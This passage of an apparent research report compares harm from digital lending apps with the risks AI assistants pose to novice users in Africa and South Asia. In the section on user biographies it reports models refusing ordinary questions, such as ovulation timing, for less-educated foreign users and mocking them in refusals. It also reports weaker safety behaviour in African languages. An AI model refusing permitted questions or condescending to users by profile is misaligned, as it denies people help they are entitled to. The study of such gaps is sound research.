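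Much of the difference probably comes from who answered. Blackmon and colleagues interviewed people at markets, drew half their sample from cities, and included only active users of digital finance. They warn that their results do not represent all users. About 78% of the Kenyans had at least some secondary education, so novice users were a minority. Every survey that measured both attempts and losses found losses were much rarer.

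But a loss can be serious for the victim. The median Ugandan victim lost $22 in the latest incident, or 23% of the median monthly household income in the areas surveyed. The median Kenyan victim lost $19, and 81% of the Kenyan sample would struggle to find $100 within a month. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cyber resilience must focus on marginalized individuals not just institutions* (2023) likewise argues that losing a day's or a week's wages is serious for people who live from day to day, even though the sum looks trivial beside a bank's losses.

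Fraud cost people in the Kenyan sample an average of $9.08 a year, counting those who lost nothing. Across Kenya's roughly 31 million users of digital finance, that would come to about $280 million a year. The estimate is rough because city residents make up half the sample but a quarter of users nationally.

### Why few victims complain

Official complaint figures gave little warning of the trouble with lending apps in India. The central bank's portal received 2,562 complaints about the apps from January 2020 to March 2021, according to Inc42's *RBI Spots 600 Illegal Lending Apps Out Of 1,100*. That is about 170 a month in a country of 1.4 billion people. News reports of suicides began to appear in May 2020, and the bank set up its working group in January 2021. Victims had already described their treatment on social media, where regulators were not looking. CGAP's *Analyzing Social Media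 to Spot Digital Consumer Credit Risks in India* argues that signs of aggressive debt collection were visible there before the first news reports of suicides.

People drop out at several points between losing money and making a complaint. In Uganda, Blackmon and colleagues asked customers who had been overcharged by agents what they thought should happen. Of these customers, 53% believed the provider should compensate them, 18% knew how to ask for compensation, and 4% had asked. Only 22% of Ugandans and 32% of Kenyans formally reported the last fraud attempt they experienced. Among people who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or service problems, 27% in Uganda and 43% in Kenya sought redress.

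Giving up on recovering lost money can be sensible. Of the Ugandans who sought redress, only 20% got any money back, and better-educated people were more likely to succeed. Nearly a fifth of those who sought redress spent money on the attempt, mostly on airtime or travel. They spent $4.32 on average, about a fifth of the median fraud loss.

Others stay quiet out of shame. In both countries, at least two thirds of fraud victims felt embarrassed or ashamed. In 2020, Blackmon and colleagues asked Kenyans who was to blame for their worst problem with digital finance, and 49% said "myself" while 19% said the mobile money provider. Many had sent money to a wrong number, so some of the self-blame was reasonable.

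The Indian borrowers blamed themselves even when a lender had abused them. Ramesh and colleagues found that many felt grateful to the apps, which had helped when banks and relatives would not. One said it was impossible to find fault with an app that "helps us when all others have abandoned us". A novice user who has finally found a patient adviser in an AI assistant may be just as reluctant to complain about it.

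### Why less educated users report fewer scams

In Uganda, better-educated people reported more fraud attempts than others. Kenyans with more schooling also reported more problems of all kinds in 2020. Blackmon, Mazer and Warren suggest that educated people may use the services more, be more aware of problems, or be more willing to tell an interviewer about them.

Awareness matters because a survey can only count attempts that people recognised. Roughly,

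reported rate = share contacted × share who recognise the scam × share who tell the interviewer

Suppose scammers contact 80% of people in each of two groups, and everyone who recognises a scam reports it. If 90% of those contacted in the first group and 60% in the second recognise the scam, the surveys will show rates of 72% and 48%. The second group looks safer, although scammers contact its members just as often and fool them more easily.

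Less educated Ugandans also reported fewer losses. If failing to recognize scams were the whole explanation, they should have reported more, because missing money is easier to notice than a lie. Better-educated Ugandans use more financial providers and probably have more money in their accounts, so fraudsters may have more chances to reach them and more to take.

But losses can also go unrecognised. Another 6% of Ugandans lost money for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging, and more than a quarter of them could not say what had happened. Some may have been victims of fraud without knowing it. The pattern also does not hold everywhere, as Blackmon and colleagues found no significant difference in reported attempts by education, poverty or financial literacy in the 2025 Kenyan survey. These surveys cannot show whether novice users face fewer scams or notice fewer of them.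 To find out, researchers would have to show people real and fake messages and count their mistakes.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Fraudsters pose as mobile money staff because customers trust the company. In Kenya, 65% of people say they fully trust their mobile money provider. An assistant that appears inside WhatsApp, or that a ministry recommends on the radio, may gain trust in the same way. It can politely recommend the wrong dose of a medicine from its official number without asking for a PIN, so the usual warning signs of a scam don't help users spot bad advice.

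Like lending apps, AI assistants can gain access to private information, although users mostly provide it themselves. A phone can block an app from reading the contact list, but it can't stop someone from telling an assistant about a pregnancy or a debt. In GiveDirectly's pilot in Rwanda, recipients confided in an assistant whose messages staff could read. Relatives may also be able to read such messages. About one in three Kenyans who protect their phone with a PIN or password say somebody else knows it.

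Redress for an assistant's bad advice may be even harder to get than redress in finance. A fraud victim can usually point to a date, an amount and a phone number. If a farmer's goats die two weeks after a voice call with an assistant, there may be no record of the advice, and the farmer may blame the disease. Even a farmer who suspects the assistant may not know whether to complain to the charity that runs it, the company that built the model, or the phone company. So complaints are likely to reveal even less about bad advice than they did about abusive lending.

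The biggest difference between assistants and lending apps is that using an assistant doesn't put people in debt. Abusive lenders profited from high fees and had a reason to frighten borrowers, or shame them in front of neighbours, into paying. A charity gains nothing when its assistant gives a parent the wrong advice about a fever. Users can also stop at any time without a penalty. When the operator finds a mistake, it can often correct it for everyone at once, whereas blocking one scammer's number doesn't stop the others.

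This difference would shrink if operators began to earn commissions on loans their assistants recommend, or let assistants make payments. For now, the history of digital finance is more useful for understanding how harm stays hidden than why it occurs. It is a good reason for operators to look for mistakes themselves, keep records of the advice and limit who can read private messages, but a weaker reason to expect deliberate abuse from a non-profit farming or health service.

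### Do complaints and case reports show average harm?

Supporters of early access can reply that this evidence does not show that phone-based finance made people worse off on average. Sixty suicides are a terrible toll, but judging the average effect also requires knowing how many people borrowed and what would have happened to them without the apps. A survey in which 33% of borrowers report harassment also lacks a comparison group.

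The alternatives to lending apps were sometimes worse. Ramesh and colleagues interviewed one borrower who had once taken 2,000 rupees from a local moneylender, who wanted 500 rupees in interest within a month and harassed him for it. The borrower then turned to an app, which gave him three months and charged 300. A flawed assistant may likewise be better than a careless drug seller.

Studies comparing borrowers with similar people who had no loan found no harm to the average borrower's finances, according to Innovations for Poverty Action. Its researchers still call for stronger consumer protection, citing good descriptive evidence of hidden prices, overcharging and predatory debt collection, which an average can mask. In half of the studies of how digital loans affected borrowers' welfare, the average loan was under $3. Loans that small could hardly do much good or harm, so those results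 are weak evidence about an app that lends $27 and then messages the borrower's whole family.

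## Did digital credit harm its borrowers?

The two views first disagree over whether digital loans hurt the average borrower. Most of the evidence that they did not comes from three studies, in Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. If the loans did cause harm on average, people who want protections in place before AI assistants spread widely have a precedent in a popular phone service that made poor customers worse off. Otherwise, supporters of early access can argue that the alarm over digital credit was exaggerated, and that alarm over AI assistants may be too.

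Comparing digital borrowers with other people cannot by itself show whether the loans did harm. GSMA's *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?* describes a survey in five countries in which people with digital loans were more likely to be behind on their debts than other borrowers. Kirui, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?*, used national Kenyan surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024 and found that people with app-based loans had less put aside for emergencies than similar people without them. Harmful loans would produce these patterns, but the patterns could also arise because people who are already short of money are the most likely to apply for a loan. The same method links saving through mobile banking to a 14-point rise in emergency saving, which may reflect little more than that people inclined to save do both.

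A fair test needs something close to luck to decide who can borrow.

### Kenya: just above and just below the cut-off

Credit scores provide that kind of luck. A lender gives each customer a score and refuses loans to everyone below a fixed number. Someone who scores one point above that number is much like someone who scores one point below it, but only the first can borrow. Regression discontinuity compares people on the two sides. Researchers fit a line to the outcome on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the lines where they reach it:

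Y = α + βD + γ₁(X − c) + γ₂(X − c)D + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether a household skipped meals. X is the person's score, c is the cut-off, and D is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for people below. The constant α is the expected outcome just below the cut-off, the two γ terms let the outcome rise or fall with the score on each side, and ε covers everything else. β is the jump in the outcome at the cut-off, which is the effect of being allowed to borrow. The method fails if customers can raise their own scores above the cut-off.

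*Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019) studied M-Shwari, a Kenyan loan that costs 7.5% for 30 days, by comparing customers whose credit scores fell just above and just below the cut-off for borrowing. Customers never saw their scores. The researchers selected 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off, and reached 4,136 of them by phone more than a year and a half later. The average loan was about $4.80, and people borrowed about $40 in total over 18 months.

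Nearly 90% of the households had suffered an illness, a death, a lost job or a similar blow in the previous six months. About 68% had gone without something as a result just below the cut-off, and the share was 6.3 percentage points lower just above it. The researchers found no effect on savings or assets, and no sign that interest payments had become a burden. The loans added to people's other borrowing rather than replacing it.

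The benefit is real but limited. As the researchers who ran the Malawi study point out on VoxEU, about 60% of households with access to the loan still had to cut back after a shock. The Kenyan study's design also understates both the good and bad effects of borrowing, because people below the cut-off could qualify later by saving with M-Shwari. By the time of the survey, 21% of them had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 34% of those above the cut-off. The result applies only to people near the cut-off. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* warns that borrowers with other characteristics might fare differently.

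### Malawi: an expensive loan of $1.40

*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2024) studied a smaller and much more expensive loan in Malawi, which the phone company Airtel offers under the name Kutchova. About two thirds of eligible customers could borrow at most 1,000 kwacha ($1.40) at first. Borrowers owed a 10% fee after 15 days, which is about 243% a year before compounding (10 × 365 ÷ 15).

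Borrowers also paid withdrawal and late fees. Withdrawing a 1,000-kwacha loan in cash cost 8%, so the borrower had about 920 in hand and owed 1,100. Missing the deadline, even by minutes, added a late fee of 12.5% of the loan and raised the debt to 1,225. After another 15 days, a second late fee of 10% raised it to 1,325, or 44% more than the borrower received in cash.

Customers had no good way to know this in advance. Airtel's published terms listed a 2.5% late fee, and the phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention one. A text message gave the true figure about a day before the loan was due. Even Brailovskaya and colleagues discovered it only when they analysed the company's loan records.

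Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. They repaid 47% in full but late and 4% in part, and never repaid the remaining 11%. About a fifth of the loans that missed the deadline were settled within a day. In those cases the borrower already had the money in the account, and Airtel's system collected it along with the late fee. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Park, Blumenstock and Robinson, 2022) reports that late fees kept the product profitable although 15% of loans were never fully repaid. The lender therefore had little financial reason to make the deadline clearer.

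The charges were small. Excluding the withdrawal fee, Airtel could charge at most 325 kwacha on a 1,000-kwacha loan. That was about 45 US cents, roughly the price of painkillers.

Brailovskaya and colleagues measured the effect of the loans by comparing customers with scores from 827 to 842, on either side of a cut-off at 834. About 4,000 answered a phone survey. A third of those who just qualified had borrowed, and those who borrowed took about $5.70 in total over nine months. People who qualified were 12 percentage points more likely to say they were satisfied with their financial well-being, from a base of 55%. A broader index of financial security did not change, and neither did savings or debt, although the estimates for those two were imprecise. The median emergency in the survey required $26, and almost nobody used the loans to cope with one.

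The 12-point gain in satisfaction is surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the third of people who borrowed, their satisfaction must have risen by about 35 points (12 ÷ 0.34), a large increase for $5.70. Some people who never borrowed may have been reassured by knowing that a loan was available, or chance may have inflated the estimate. The result is stronger evidence that the loans did no great harm on average than that they did good. Among borrowers, 90% liked the product and 12% regretted a loan.

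### A lesson about fees that increased borrowing

Most customers did not know the terms, so Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether teaching them would help, in a randomised trial with 26,467 newly eligible customers. One group received automated calls with a 15-minute interactive voice response (IVR) lesson about a shopkeeper deciding whether to pay for stock with a digital loan or with money from elsewhere. The lesson stated the 10% fee and the due date, warned of late fees, showed how borrowing costs add up and suggested using savings instead. Three text messages repeated the terms.

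A second group received only the text messages, a third heard a three-minute call that merely mentioned the loan, and a fourth received nothing. About half of those invited to the long lesson took part, in return for a small airtime payment.

The lesson taught people about the loan terms. Three months later, 30% of the group that received nothing knew that the fee was 10%, and the share was 18 percentage points higher in the lesson group. The gains were similar for knowing the due date and knowing that late fees existed. The text messages alone had no measurable effect on what people knew.

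But people offered the lesson borrowed more over the next nine months. The share who took a loan was 1.9 percentage points higher than the untreated group's roughly 41%, and the amount they borrowed was about 9% higher. Because they took more loans, they also had more chances to default, and the share who had ever defaulted rose by 1.6 percentage points from 19.7%. The published article reports no gain in timely repayment. An earlier draft reported a slight improvement, which J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi* still repeats in places.

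The warning about costs may have attracted customers who had expected the loan to cost more. About 65% of those who completed the lesson said the loan was cheaper than they had thought. They may have been right, because other credit in Malawi is also expensive. Savings groups charged more than 20% for about two months, and moneylenders 36%. The lesson also made the loan look cheaper than it was, because it quoted the official late fee of 2.5%. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, since few people had known of any late fee before.

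The increases in borrowing and default are small, and the groups were not perfectly matched. In the month before the lesson, people in the lesson group were already 1.9 points more likely to have borrowed. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjusted effect on borrowing is no larger than the original imbalance. The evidence that knowledge did not improve repayment is firmer. The researchers also compared existing borrowers who heard the lesson a few days before their loan was due with those who heard it just after, and the first group did no better at repaying.

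### Nigeria: approval by lottery

In the Nigerian study, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues worked with a smartphone lender that approved a random half of the applicants in the trial whatever their credit score. The other half had to pass the usual test. The key comparison is among people with low scores, because chance decided whether they could borrow. The lender also varied the size of the first loan at random, from about $3 to $36.

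An earlier version of the paper, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), describes loans that usually ran for 28 days at 15% to 22% a month, with no late fee. The average first loan was $15, and people borrowed an average of $56 in the roughly three months before the survey. Among applicants with low scores, automatic approval raised borrowing from this lender by about $30 and reduced borrowing from friends and family.

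Digital credit also raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread). Most of the gain came from lower scores on a nine-question test for depression. Larger loans made no difference. Björkegren and colleagues found no significant effect on income, spending, resilience to shocks or women's economic power, and could rule out large effects in either direction.

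The loans eased depression by a surprisingly large amount. In a review the researchers cite, cash transfers worth many times as much improved mental health by only about 0.1 standard deviations on average. The timing may have helped, since people got the loan when they asked for money. But borrowers still owed 46% of what they had borrowed when the interviewers called, so many had enjoyed the benefit before meeting the full cost. Of those who borrowed, 23% had already defaulted at least once.

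The survey also reached few of the people in the lottery. The lender enrolled 46,937 applicants and invited them all by text message, but the main analysis covers only 1,618. People who had been automatically approved were slightly less likely to take part. The researchers gave more weight to the groups that responded less, but weighting can't show whether the borrowers who did not respond were in trouble, and someone avoiding a lender's calls may also avoid a researcher's.

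### A newer Kenyan study finds higher incomes

The most favourable evidence is also the most recent. *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses records from another Kenyan lender, which had randomly approved some applicants it would normally have rejected. It compares 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 refused applicants. According to the 2024 draft by Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, the borrowers' self-reported monthly income ended up 20.8% higher than if it had changed in the same way as the refused applicants' income. The borrowers also travelled to more cities and handled larger sums by phone.

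None of the three older studies found a gain in income, and the gain reported here is open to doubt. The lender recorded people's income when they applied for a loan, so the researchers could follow only those who applied again. Borrowers who did badly, defaulted and never returned to the lender would be missing. Matching people by credit score and application date reduces this problem but does not remove it.

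Chen and colleagues ran a second test with data that the lender's app collected automatically, whether or not the person applied again. The results for transactions and travel were similar, but the test could not measure income or follow people after they deleted the app. One of the researchers, Omri Even-Tov, told Zawya that results from a single lender may not apply to the whole market, where some companies are predatory.

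### How a harmless average can hide serious harm

Innovations for Poverty Action and the Center for Effective Global Action, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, reported the finding of no average harm in a joint synthesis that appeared before the Chen study. They also found that the average borrower gained nothing economically but felt modestly better. The synthesis's stated aim is to "temper both the fears of critics and optimism of proponents". Many reports of abuse can be accurate even if borrowers were not harmed on average.

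The simplest explanation is that the loans in these studies were very small. Lending apps in India now approve loans averaging 16,000 rupees, or about $170, according to ThePrint. That is more than a hundred times the standard first loan in Malawi, and nobody has tested whether the Malawi result holds for loans that large.

An average also lets gains offset losses. If 95 borrowers gain $2 each and five lose $30 each, the average borrower is 40 cents better off. A study that reports only this average will show a small benefit, even though one borrower in 20 has lost a significant sum.

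Serious harm can also affect too few people to show up in a survey. Suppose the Malawi loans had pushed 2% of borrowers into severe distress. Only a third of eligible customers borrowed, so this would affect about 0.7% of the people above the cut-off. That is well below the margin of error in a simple comparison of two groups of 2,000 people, which is about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and regression discontinuity is less precise.

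In Malawi, younger and better-educated borrowers paid the most in late fees, largely because they borrowed more. Brailovskaya and colleagues conclude that the people most likely to make costly mistakes were not the poorest. This is mildly reassuring about novice users, but even a fee small enough for an office worker to overlook may leave a labourer unable to buy a meal.

In *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a lender in sub-Saharan Africa among borrowers whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. Offering four weekly instalments raised the share who paid anything from 16% to 25%. A different text message, telling borrowers that repaying would make them eligible for a new loan, did not increase repayment and may have worsened their stress and sense of financial security. If so, threats to a borrower's family could presumably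 do far more harm.

The lenders in the main studies had no such methods on record. The main penalty at both Airtel and the Nigerian lender was refusing further loans. M-Shwari reported unpaid debts to a credit bureau after 120 days. These were established companies that let researchers examine their records. As Park and colleagues point out in their review of eight studies, a lender that blackmails its customers is unlikely to do that. They add that even among these relatively trustworthy lenders, one had changed its late fees without telling customers. Harsher treatment does occur outside the studies. Zawya describes a Kenyan trader who borrowed 10,000 shillings ($77), received only 6,000 and began getting calls about repayment within days.

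The borrowers were not novice users either. Park and colleagues report that people in the studies they reviewed averaged 10.8 to 14.2 years of schooling, compared with national averages of 6.6 years in Kenya, 4.7 in Malawi and 6.7 in Nigeria. Everyone in the Nigerian trial had a smartphone and a bank account. Credit scoring excluded many inexperienced people before the studies began, because lenders such as Airtel required at least six months of mobile money use. None of the studies shows what happens when someone who cannot read the terms takes a first loan.

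### What this record predicts about AI assistants

Small loans from established lenders did not leave the average borrower measurably worse off, despite high prices and customers who did not understand the terms. On this question, the evidence favors supporters of early access. People who want protections in place before a service expands therefore cannot cite digital credit as a service that harmed most of its users, but they can cite the severe harm to a minority, which the averages did not show. There is also little support for claims of large benefits, since the studies with the strongest designs found no rise in income.

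Trials of assistants could miss a similar minority, so researchers would need to look for it by asking about specific losses and tracing people who had stopped using the service. The Malawi study also shows the risk of relying on what a provider publishes. Independent economists working with the company still taught customers the wrong late fee, and only the transaction records exposed the mistake. For an assistant, the equivalent record would be a log of its answers.

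Operators may hope that explaining an assistant's faults will make people use it more carefully. After the literacy lesson in Malawi, people understood the loan better, found it less frightening and used it slightly more, but the behaviour that cost them money did not improve. A lesson about checking an assistant's answers might work better than one about fees, but better knowledge alone would not show that people were safer.

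Changing the product may help borrowers more than explaining it. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023) used regression discontinuity in *Too Fast, Too Furious?* and found that borrowers from a Mexican lender were 21% less likely to default when their loans took 20 hours to arrive instead of ten. The borrowers did not need to learn anything, and it is unclear why the delay helped. Delaying an AI assistant's answer would be a poor safeguard for a parent asking about a child with a high fever.

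Rules meant to protect people can also cut them off from a service. Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026), in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing*, estimate that a single interest-rate cap on all Kenyan lenders would end credit for high-risk borrowers and leave people worse off overall. The estimate comes from an economic model rather than observed results, because Kenya's actual cap exempted M-Shwari. Barring assistants from answering any health questions could similarly leave people with no clinic nearby worse off.

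The credit studies cannot be used to predict how much harm bad advice would do. A lender limits how much it risks on a new customer, which also limits what the customer can lose in fees. The Malawian borrower started at $1.40 and could borrow more only after repaying. An assistant has no such limit, so a first-time user can ask about a planting date in one message and the dose of a medicine in the next. An operator could similarly start new users on subjects where a wrong answer does little harm, but people with nobody else to ask would then have to wait for help with their most important questions.

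## Do novice users get worse answers?

People who know a subject can often spot a bad answer and ignore it, so novice users would be at greater risk even if assistants treated everyone alike. There are also reasons to expect that novices get worse answers. A model may respond differently to someone who seems poorly educated, misunderstand their language, spelling or speech, or give sensible general advice that is dangerous for them. Researchers have measured these problems separately, mostly with invented or experienced users.

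### The same questions from different people

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked three models the same multiple-choice questions, but varied a short biography of the supposed user placed before each one. One biography was of Alexei, a Russian villager with little schooling who described himself in imperfect English. Another was of Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. For comparison, the researchers also asked each question without a biography.

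The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option, so refusals lowered its accuracy.

All three models did worse on TruthfulQA when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Accuracy fell most for users like Alexei, who had both disadvantages. The researchers also wrote biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, changing only the education level and the country. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

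| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus scored about four points lower when a biography described the user as a less educated American, and 26 points lower when it described a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama 3 did worse with every biography than with none, even the well-educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its score.

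Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. GPT-4 almost never refused. Claude would not tell one villager on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, but it answered correctly for other users. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of them, including imitations of broken English.

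Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. Human raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage models from answering people they could mislead.

The biographies were caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people mention that they fish before asking a chatbot about physics. But assistants that remember earlier conversations can build a similar description of a user over time. The models are also old, dating from 2023 and 2024, although MIT News' *Study* reports that the researchers presented the work at a conference in January 2026.

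*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closest to repeating the test on newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. It kept the English correct but found that the user's apparent reading level, expertise and willingness to believe things could still change whether a model got a factual question right. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on understanding emotions and found that adding a user profile to the model's memory significantly changed the results of 11, nearly always for the worse. Several strong models did worse for users facing economic or social barriers than for wealthy, well-connected ones.

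The problem therefore persisted in the models of 2024. Both studies predate the leading models of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on those models. GPT-4's steady scores on the science questions show that a large gap was avoidable even with older technology.

### Beginner's English and typing errors

Many people reveal their education through their writing without mentioning it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite standard test questions in the English of beginners with eight first languages. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original questions correctly, but 69% to 74% of the rewritten ones. Severe typing errors alone lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. Beginner's English and severe typing errors together lowered it to between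 64% and 68%.

Typing errors lowered scores more when the task was to follow detailed instructions. GPT-5.2's score on such a test fell from 0.78 to 0.64 with beginner's English and to 0.53 with severe typing errors.

These are large drops for a strong model, but they may overstate the problem. The software was supposed to preserve the meaning of each question, but simplifying an expert-level question can easily remove something needed to answer it. Real beginners also ask about different things. A farmer who types "goat no eat 2 day what do" has left out most of the grammar, but a model can probably work out the meaning.

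A larger experiment, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), found smaller effects. It used a model to translate Chinese users' real requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 open models, which anyone can download and run. It rated each request from 1 to 4 on five aspects of fluency. A one-point improvement on one aspect generally raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

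The content of the request and its mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation, mattered most. Grammar and vocabulary mattered less. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they gave less organised answers to poorly organised requests. Someone who asks for help with a job application because they find writing difficult may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent writer would. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of two human readers (correlation 0.55).

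### Medical questions in Swahili and Zulu

Users can write in languages other than English, but models tend to be less accurate in them. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared English with 13 local languages on questions unrelated to local culture. Every model did better in English, even when the other language was Chinese or French.

*HealMed* (2026) measures the accuracy gap between languages in medicine. Physicians and other medical experts checked translations of 1,000 English test items into eight languages, and the researchers tested 14 models on the multiple-choice questions and a similar reasoning task. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in English and five other widely used languages. In those three less-resourced languages, the commercial models scored 79% to 84%, while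 none of the nine open or specialised medical models exceeded 60%.

Averages over several languages understate how much worse models do in some of them. Across all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Models trained for medicine also had large gaps. Some of the difference between commercial and open models may be due to age, since several open models came out in 2024 or early 2025.

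Ten of the models also wrote full answers to medical questions, and an AI judge scored these answers from 1 to 5. Scores were below 3 for 10% of the English answers, 47% of the Swahili and 60% of the Zulu. Wrong medical terms and clumsy language were the main faults. GPT-5.4 did as well in the less-resourced languages as in the others. It also hardly ever refused to answer, unlike Claude 3 Opus in the biography experiment.

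These results are encouraging for Swahili speakers whose assistant runs on a leading commercial model, but less so for users of a public service that has chosen a small open model to save money or to keep patient data in the country. *HealMed* also used clear, complete questions checked by experts, so it did not test how well the models understand a worried parent who mixes Swahili with English and misspells both.

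### Weaker safeguards outside English

Developers train models to turn down dangerous requests and to respond carefully to people in distress. How well these safeguards work also depends on the language. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested them in ten African languages, using safe and unsafe requests based on local situations and checked by native speakers. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for handling safety in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Among small models, Gemma 4 E4B fell from 82.2 in English to 46.3 in the African languages, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. Another GPT-5.6 model did the scoring and may have favoured Luna, but the small models' drops are too large for that to explain.

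The researchers also found that some models seemed safe because their answers made no sense. A garbled reply to a request for poison doesn't help the user, so a simple test might count it as a refusal. But the same model would probably also give a useless answer to someone who asked in Wolof what to do after a child swallowed pesticide. Azime and colleagues therefore scored language quality separately. Even GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for language quality in the African languages, compared with 99.0 in English.

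Government safety institutes from several countries found a smaller gap when they tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in every language stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English level. In Kiswahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway, and they produced more invented or meaningless text. The two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

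Weaker safeguards can affect people who mean no harm. In *Do generative AI chatbots keep us safe from conspiracy theories?*, FitzGerald describes early results from a test of four chatbots, including WhatsApp's Meta AI. The chatbots more often encouraged users to explore conspiracy theories in languages with less training data. She gives no figures, and none of the nine languages tested is from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

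### When the software mishears the question

People who ask questions aloud depend on speech recognition software, whose mistakes researchers usually measure as a word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words.

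Speech recognition error rates vary widely with language and place. *Voice of India* (2026) found word error rates of about 4% in the northern district of Nainital and 44% in Mannarakkat in the south. Rates were below 10% across most of the Hindi-speaking north, but higher where people speak Bhojpuri or Maithili. In *AfriVox-v2* (2026), which tests African speech recorded in everyday conditions, the best system averaged 23.8%. For Bambara, the main language of Mali, the best system in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) had an error rate of 47.5%, and every version of OpenAI's widely used Whisper software exceeded 100%.

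Suppose a farmer's question contains three words that must be right: the crop, the pest and the quantity. If the software gets each word wrong 23.8% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all three right in 44% of questions (0.762³). With a 10% error rate, the share would be 73%. Real errors cluster in the noisiest recordings, so the true shares may be higher, and the model can sometimes guess a garbled word from the rest of the sentence. But names of crops and chemicals are often harder to recognise than everyday words.

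*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) shows why the average error rate can mislead. Google's software had a fairly good word error rate of 16.2% in Hindi, but ranked only seventh when the researchers gave more weight to important farming terms. Farm recordings also contain wind, machinery and other people's voices. Digital Green's *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) notes that a relative or extension worker often talks while helping the farmer use the app. Isolating the main speaker cut word errors by up to 66% in languages where recordings often had several voices.

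Digital Green's staff add that nobody gets a warning when the transcript is wrong. Someone who can read may see on the screen that "maize" has become "rice", but a caller who hears only the answer has to notice that it doesn't fit the question.

More training data helps some languages more than others. *WaxalNet* (2026) tested models given further training on natural speech in 19 African languages. The best model got an average of 9.8% of characters wrong, with 2.8% wrong for Luganda and 23.5% for Ikposo. These are errors in single letters, so the share of words with a mistake would be higher.

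### One in five health conversations

Most of this research uses prepared questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) uses questions people really asked. It draws on 202,590 donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 15,555 of which concerned health. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had used the same conversations to describe ChatGPT's everyday uses.

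An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated every health-related reply for the likelihood and severity of harm and the adequacy of any warnings. It then gave each reply an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Each conversation's score was that of its lowest-scoring reply, and conversations scoring 3 or lower counted as high-risk.

Most conversations were safe by this measure, and the median score was 6. But the share that were high-risk ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. Only 8% to 12% of conversations about general health information were high-risk, compared with 33% to 48% of those about symptoms, existing conditions or medicines. People with no doctor nearby are especially likely to need help with the last three topics.

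In each country, more than half of the users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. A few health conversations per user can produce a figure that high. The median user had five, and if each had an independent one-in-five chance of being high-risk, 67% of users with five would have at least one high-risk conversation (1 − 0.8⁵).

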